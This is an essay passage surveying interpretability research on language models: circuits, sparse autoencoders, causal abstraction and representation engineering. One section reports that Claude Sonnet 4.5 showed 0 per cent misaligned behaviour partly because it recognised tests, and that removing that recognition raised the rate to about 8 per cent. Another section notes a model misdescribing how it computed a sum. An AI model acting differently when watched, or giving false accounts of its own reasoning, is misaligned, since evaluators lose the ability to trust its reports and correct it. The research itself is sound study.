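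The features can also be active when no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. A neuroscientist who had studied only references might have called it a publication-date feature, just as lesions made some of the processor's transistors look specific to *Donkey Kong*.

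When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph for its original answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. The model's account is a correct functional analysis of a system that adds by the school method, but not of the model itself.

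### The case for starting from circuits

Lindsey and colleagues argue that examples like this show why researchers should start at a low level of explanation. Training can produce mechanisms that nobody expects, and researchers who test only their own hypotheses will miss them. Once someone has the right hypothesis, simpler tools may be enough to test it. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the hypothesis will be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable.

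Their best example is poetry. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. They then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" before the second line began in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

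Researchers who start with circuits still make assumptions. They choose the labels, group the features by hand and look for steps that make sense to them. They also start with features, which are already at a higher level than neurons. Tracing a graph can take only an hour or two, but Lindsey and colleagues say they gain satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### The case for starting from the whole

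Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start with the model's overall behaviour and characteristics. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up each neuron's contribution. A language model is also a complex system with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. They argue that if someone could explain such a model in a paragraph, engineers could probably have built a much simpler one. A short explanation will also omit the unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

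They support this with earlier results from the field. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing a group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

The comparison with weather works only for some of a model's capacities. A meteorologist can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure average over them, just as one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building after a few hours. The last digit of a sum is not an average, so to explain why the model answers 98, we have to know which features the researchers changed. The argument about length is also weaker for particular capacities than for whole models, since a few sentences can describe the two routes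 for addition. But the unexpected answer of 91 is the sort of exception that Hendrycks and Hiscott say a short explanation leaves out.

They propose representation engineering, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them to change traits such as honesty. Features are also patterns across many neurons, so the two sides disagree more about how to find the unit than about its size. Researchers who use representation engineering choose a trait and look for the matching pattern, while those who use autoencoders find patterns first and then try to interpret them.

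Chalmers has a different reason for studying the whole. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a model in which *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the full proposition, since it could believe that an outcome has happened or have the goal of bringing it about. He suggests that they try to build a thought log listing these propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

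Chalmers wants to identify a system's attitudes from its internal workings, rather than ascribe them from behaviour alone. One of his examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They could tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed that activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. This change in its moves is good evidence that the network represents the board.

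The evidence for beliefs in language models is weaker. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably give that advice and complete the phrase that way. The researchers may therefore have changed something narrower than a belief, such as which words the model generates after certain others.

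Chalmers does not claim that attitudes are the only correct level of explanation. He thinks explaining a system by its algorithms will often give better predictions, while explaining it by its attitudes can give its reasons and reveal generalisations that are hard to see in the algorithms. Both explanations can be true because a goal belongs to the whole model, and the combined activity of the model's features could realise it, much as the cells' joint activity realises a rat's navigation.

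### Choosing a level by what it helps to do

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took a more practical position in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but were disappointed with the progress. They now recommend choosing a task that shows whether a method helps, and trying the simplest methods first.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

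Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity from a few features. It was unclear what an improvement in that score meant. The team learned more from trying to use the features. For example, they predicted that classifiers built from the features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but they don't think the benefits justify the field's level of investment.

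This is a sensible way to choose a research project, and it resembles the rule that an explanation needs only enough detail to answer the question at hand. But a method can succeed at a task without showing how the model works. The two-prompt direction changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of why. Povinelli's chimpanzees also had a rule that worked, but they kept following it after the trap no longer mattered. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this risk to some extent, since they advise researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the chosen task without getting what they want.

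### A workspace in the middle layers

Some recent work makes a claim about the whole model and tests it by changing the model's internal activity. One example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. It was inspired by a theory that most processing in the brain is automatic, while a small set of representations, called the global workspace, is available for speaking, reasoning and many other uses.

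The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for a global workspace in a language model. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input of a system would change each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activity inside the model affects its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place it in a band of intermediate layers.

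Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Claude mostly does not need the J-space to speak fluently, recall simple facts or use correct grammar.

The individual representations in the J-space, like features, are patterns of activity. The workspace claim is at a higher level, because it concerns how the whole model makes some representations available for many tasks. It is also a claim about function. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out, the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

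The lens selects representations that are ready to be put into words, so it is not surprising that Claude can report them. The finding that removing these representations impairs some capacities and spares others is more informative, because the definition does not guarantee it. This supports treating the J-space as a component of the impaired capacities, even if it has no neurons of its own. Researchers would still need circuits to explain how "France" gets into the J-space, and how the model gets from there to "Paris" for one question and to "euro" for another.

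## Do explanations of language models connect from one level to the next?

A workspace, a circuit and a list of features can all describe the same model, but researchers still have to show how these descriptions fit together. They are better placed to do this than neuroscientists. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change every small part of a neural network exactly, which they can't do with a brain, an economy or the weather. They can record the activity of some neurons while the network processes one text, insert it while the network processes another, and repeat this thousands of times. This lets them test directly whether a step in an algorithm corresponds to certain activity in the network.

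### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, and someone proposes that it uses the algorithm (*a* + *b*) + *c*, which finds *a* + *b* before adding *c*. Correct answers don't show this, since the network could also work out *a* + (*b* + *c*) or have memorised the totals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses an arithmetic example to describe a suitable test, called an interchange intervention:

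1. Give the network a source input, such as 4, 5, 6, and record the activity that supposedly carries *a* + *b*. If the proposal is right, this activity stands for 9.
2. Give the network a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. Left alone, it would answer 6.
3. Before it answers, replace the activity in the same place with the recorded activity.

The algorithm predicts 9 + 3, so the answer should change from 6 to 12. However, an answer of 12 doesn't settle the matter. If the activity really carries *b* + *c*, the swap replaces 5 with 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. A different source input separates the two possibilities:

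| What the swapped activity carries | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a task with only two possible answers, an accuracy of 50 per cent may mean nothing, because guessing would do as well.

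The general idea, called causal abstraction, is to compare two ways of finding an intervention's effect. Suppose one neuron's activity is always a tenth of *a* + *b*, and the output neuron's activity is a tenth of the total. A researcher can change the first neuron from 0.3 to 0.9, run the network, and translate the resulting output of 1.2 as 12. Or she can translate the intervention first, changing *a* + *b* from 3 to 9 in the algorithm, which also gives 12. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two methods always give the same result.

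This requires more than decoding, because researchers may be able to decode *a* + *b* from activity that has no effect on the answer.

The test also makes precise something Lycan needed. The algorithm and the network are levels of realisation, but each inner step of the algorithm must also have its own counterpart in the network. To pass the test, a psychologist's division into tasks would therefore have to match a division of what carries them out.

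Geiger and colleagues show that this kind of abstraction consists of ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating some of their values as the same. In one of their examples, a network uses three units to find the larger of two positive numbers. One unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and each gives 0 if its result is negative. The third adds the two numbers. The output is half the sum of the three units. For 5 and 3, the units give 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. We can replace the third unit with direct links from the inputs, merge the other two, and keep only the information about which number is larger. The result is a simple algorithm that compares the numbers and outputs the larger one.

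Exact matches carry over from one level to the next. If an algorithm exactly matches a description in terms of features, and that description exactly matches the network, the algorithm also exactly matches the network. When the matches are approximate, their errors can add up. If each of the two matches holds for 90 per cent of the same set of interventions, the algorithm may match the network for only 80 per cent of them.

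### When the translation does the work

A translation usually has to combine several neurons, because many neurons carry mixtures of unrelated things. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two units store two yes-or-no inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Their activities are 0.94 and −0.34 when only the first input is on, and 0.34 and 0.94 when only the second is on. Neither unit stands for either input, but rotating the coordinates back gives (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second. Rotations are linear translations, and most interpretability researchers use linear translations.

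Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we drop this restriction and let the translation be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that some activity in each layer would produce each possible answer. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are roughly true in practice, though not always.

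For example, a network might have memorised the totals for sets of three numbers. If its activity identifies the input as 1, 2, 3, a complicated translation can recover those numbers and compute 1 + 2 itself. When a researcher changes this sum from 3 to 9, the translation can set the network's activity to whatever produces the answer 12, which is 9 + 3. The network then passes the test for (*a* + *b*) + *c*, even though only the translation has added *a* and *b*.

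Sutter and colleagues also trained translations to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. The researchers tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but flexible translations matched the algorithm to models of every size. The translations also reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

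Flexible translations also removed a pattern that researchers might have taken for a discovery. A small network was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear translations, accuracy for two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were hard to find there. With more flexible translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

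When an algorithm can be matched to an untrained network, the translation between them is supplying steps that the network does not perform. This is a weaker objection to simple translations, which are less able to supply those steps.

### Tens of thousands of explanations

Researchers can also start with a circuit and interpret it afterwards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on networks small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

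More than one algorithm can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One could check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and output yes only if the first check is true and the second false. Another could check whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and output yes if either check is true. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. If both inputs are on, both of the first algorithm's checks are true and both of the second's are false.

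Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits by removing different combinations of neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that performed perfectly on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started with only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had matches.

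As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

Some of these explanations conflict less than one would think from the numbers. Most people can live with either kidney alone, so an experimenter who removed one kidney at a time would find two "circuits" that clean the blood, even though both kidneys contribute in the intact body. Similarly, a circuit that can do a task after researchers remove everything else may not be how the whole network does it.

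In other cases, a neuron has several explanations because Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no interpretations of its activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron detects whether at least one input is on if we count any activity above 0 as "yes", and whether both are on if we count only 2 as "yes". A better description is that it counts the inputs, but a yes-or-no interpretation can't express that.

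### Circuits in larger models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that, as in toy networks, circuits are not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether this is also true of circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a task can have several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour but overlap very little. The main idea is that a model adds up many contributions to reach an answer, and different sets of contributions can have nearly the same total. Suppose five components contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 in favour of an answer, which the model gives if the total is above 6. The first two add up to 7, and so do the other three, so either set is enough. These two circuits share no components, although the intact model uses all five. The paper attributes the effect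 to superposition.

How often this happens seems to depend on the case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Perhaps altering almost any of the neurons can change an uncertain answer.

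The results also depended on how neurons were knocked out. One method sets a neuron's activity to zero, and another replaces it with what it would have been for a different input. In one of the paper's studies, the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Zero may be a very unusual value for a neuron that is normally active, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with what the neuron usually does.

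The choice of unit creates another problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of large components with circuits of single neurons in five models. The same large components recurred across examples of a task, but also across different tasks, so they revealed little about any particular task. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general. This suggests that researchers need units between the two, which is one reason to hope that features will do better.

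### Features that divide again

If features were the basic units of a model, a good enough method should find the same ones each time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on the same layer of the small language model GPT-2. They also used two existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

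To compare autoencoders of two sizes, they added features from the larger one to the smaller one. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity because they captured something it had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

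A larger autoencoder can also learn combinations of features instead of new ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active for a blue square. The penalty for using many features at once favours the nine features, even though the six are simpler.

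Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the features. It divided a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with E, among others. This second autoencoder explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the features unexplained.

Dividing "Einstein" in this way does not necessarily reach a lower level of mechanism, because we can write any direction as a sum of others, just as we can describe a five-kilometre walk as three kilometres east and four north. The "Germany" part is a component only if it contributes to what the model does. A researcher could test this by changing that part alone and checking whether the model's answers about Einstein's country change while its answers about his work stay the same.

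### What the features leave out

Even the largest of the eight autoencoders did not reproduce GPT-2's activity exactly. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152, but doubling the number of features again reduced it only to 1.14. The difference between the real and reconstructed activity is the reconstruction error, which researchers often report as the fraction of variance unexplained. This fraction is 1 minus *R*², the measure used for predictions of the worm's neurons.

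Attribution graphs include this difference as error nodes. An error node stands for the part of the model's activity that the features do not reproduce at a particular point. Arrows lead out of it, because this activity affects later steps, but none lead in, so the graph does not explain where the activity came from. Unlike a filler term such as "process", an error node marks the gap in the explanation and gives its size.

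Recent autoencoders for attribution graphs leave a fairly large share of the variance unexplained. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, across eight training runs, this share was about 11 per cent at one layer and between 15 and 16 per cent at the next.

Smaller figures for unexplained variance can be misleading. In some models, activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others. If that direction accounts for 99 per cent of the total variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses half of the remaining variance leaves only 0.5 per cent of the total unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction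 unexplained. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features left between 12 and 33 per cent of this remaining variance unexplained.

These numbers don't measure how much of the behaviour is missing, because the model may not use all of its activity. Leask and colleagues also put the reconstructed activity back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted text. With the largest autoencoder, GPT-2 kept 98 per cent of the performance it would have lost if they had set the activity to zero. That is encouraging for ordinary text, but the remaining 2 per cent could be concentrated in rare cases. To explain one of those cases, a researcher needs to know how much the error nodes contribute to the model's answer.

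### Restricting the translation

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple translations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) takes this approach to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months. It looks for each step of a proposed algorithm in a small set of directions and tests that step with interchange interventions. Its conclusion that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition is therefore more informative than a match with an unrestricted translation.

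Sutter and colleagues' results give this reply some support. As the largest model in their study learned the task with names, the accuracy of linear translations roughly followed the model's performance, while the most flexible translations were almost perfectly accurate from the start. But linear translations sometimes did better than the model, so they may also supply part of the answer themselves.

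*Parasite Features* (2026) weakens the reply further by showing that even linear translations can link causally unrelated features into what looks like a step in an algorithm. In one case, with a more flexible translation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

An intervention that combines unrelated neurons can mislead, as a small invented network shows. Neuron *p* is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing uses it. Neuron *q* could change the verb, but it is always 0. A researcher takes a singular subject, at (−1, 0), and replaces its activity along the direction that combines *p* and *q* equally with that of a plural subject, at (1, 0). The swap adds 1 to both neurons and gives (0, 1). Now *q* is active and the verb changes, so the direction seems to carry the subject's number, even though neither neuron affects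 the verb in the intact network.

Simple translations can also miss something the model does represent. *Parasite Features* points out that a model may represent something non-linearly, so finding a spurious linear feature does not show that no real feature exists. A more flexible translation might find a step that a simple one misses, but it can also produce a step that the model does not perform.

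### Asking for predictions

A translation that has only memorised its examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, and its accuracy was low. But their flexible translations did generalise to new sentences that used familiar names, so testing only on new sentences would not have revealed this failure. It also helps to run the same analysis on an untrained network. If the algorithm matches that network just as well, the match is little evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

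Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret, because a model may not do every example of a task in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. Circuits from different versions also shared few connections, but that alone would be weak evidence of different mechanisms, since even a single behaviour can have circuits that barely overlap. The paper recommends grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly and looking for a separate circuit in each group.

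This resembles Francken's proposal to replace broad capacities with narrower ones. A circuit that explains only some additions can still explain those well, as long as researchers can say in advance which additions it covers. If they choose the additions afterwards to fit the circuit, requiring the explanation to make predictions no longer tests it.

### Living with several explanations

We could also accept more than one explanation. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is reasonable when purposes differ. Someone who wants to stop a model from talking about Einstein may need one feature for him, while someone who wants to know why the model confuses him with another physicist may need to split that feature.

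Differences in purpose don't resolve all the disagreements that Méloux and colleagues found, because they looked for conflicting explanations of the same behaviour using the same standards. They compare these explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe different underlying entities. We may not need to choose between such explanations if we only want to predict or control a network. But if one explanation has the network computing whether both inputs are on and another rules that out, they can't both be right about its intermediate steps.

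Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for choosing between explanations. An explanation could be required to account for all of the network's internal states and to give causal reasons for leaving any part out. This would exclude a circuit that ignores a backup component. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would work, because needing one more neuron doesn't make an explanation wrong.

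Several low-level explanations may also share a single higher-level explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* discusses evidence that the same component in the task with names can carry different signals for different sentence patterns while keeping its general role. If so, researchers might agree that the component copies the right name into the answer but still need different accounts of how it does so for different sentence patterns.

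### Is the method or the network at fault?

Untrained networks provide the clearest evidence of a fault in the method. They cannot do the task with names, so if they match the algorithm perfectly, the match must come from the translation. The figure of 99.96 per cent for Qwen also results from a problem with the measure, which researchers can correct by reporting the dominant direction separately. Features for combinations such as blue squares arise at least partly from how researchers train autoencoders.

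Other failures may reflect how the networks work. If a model adds up many overlapping contributions, even a perfect method should find several small sets of them that are each enough to produce the behavior. If the model adds numbers differently in different contexts, no single circuit for addition will describe all of them. Better autoencoders might reduce the reconstruction error, but part of it will remain, however many features researchers add, if some of the model's activity does not divide into a few directions at a time.

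Testing the methods on networks with a known structure is one way to separate these possibilities. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compared two pairs of objects in a particular order, and confirmed that the matching algorithm passed every interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network so that its internal steps follow a chosen algorithm. If a method finds the right algorithm in such networks and rejects the wrong ones, its failure to find a structure in a language model is better evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is still limited, because a method that works on a few dozen neurons may miss the same structure spread over millions.
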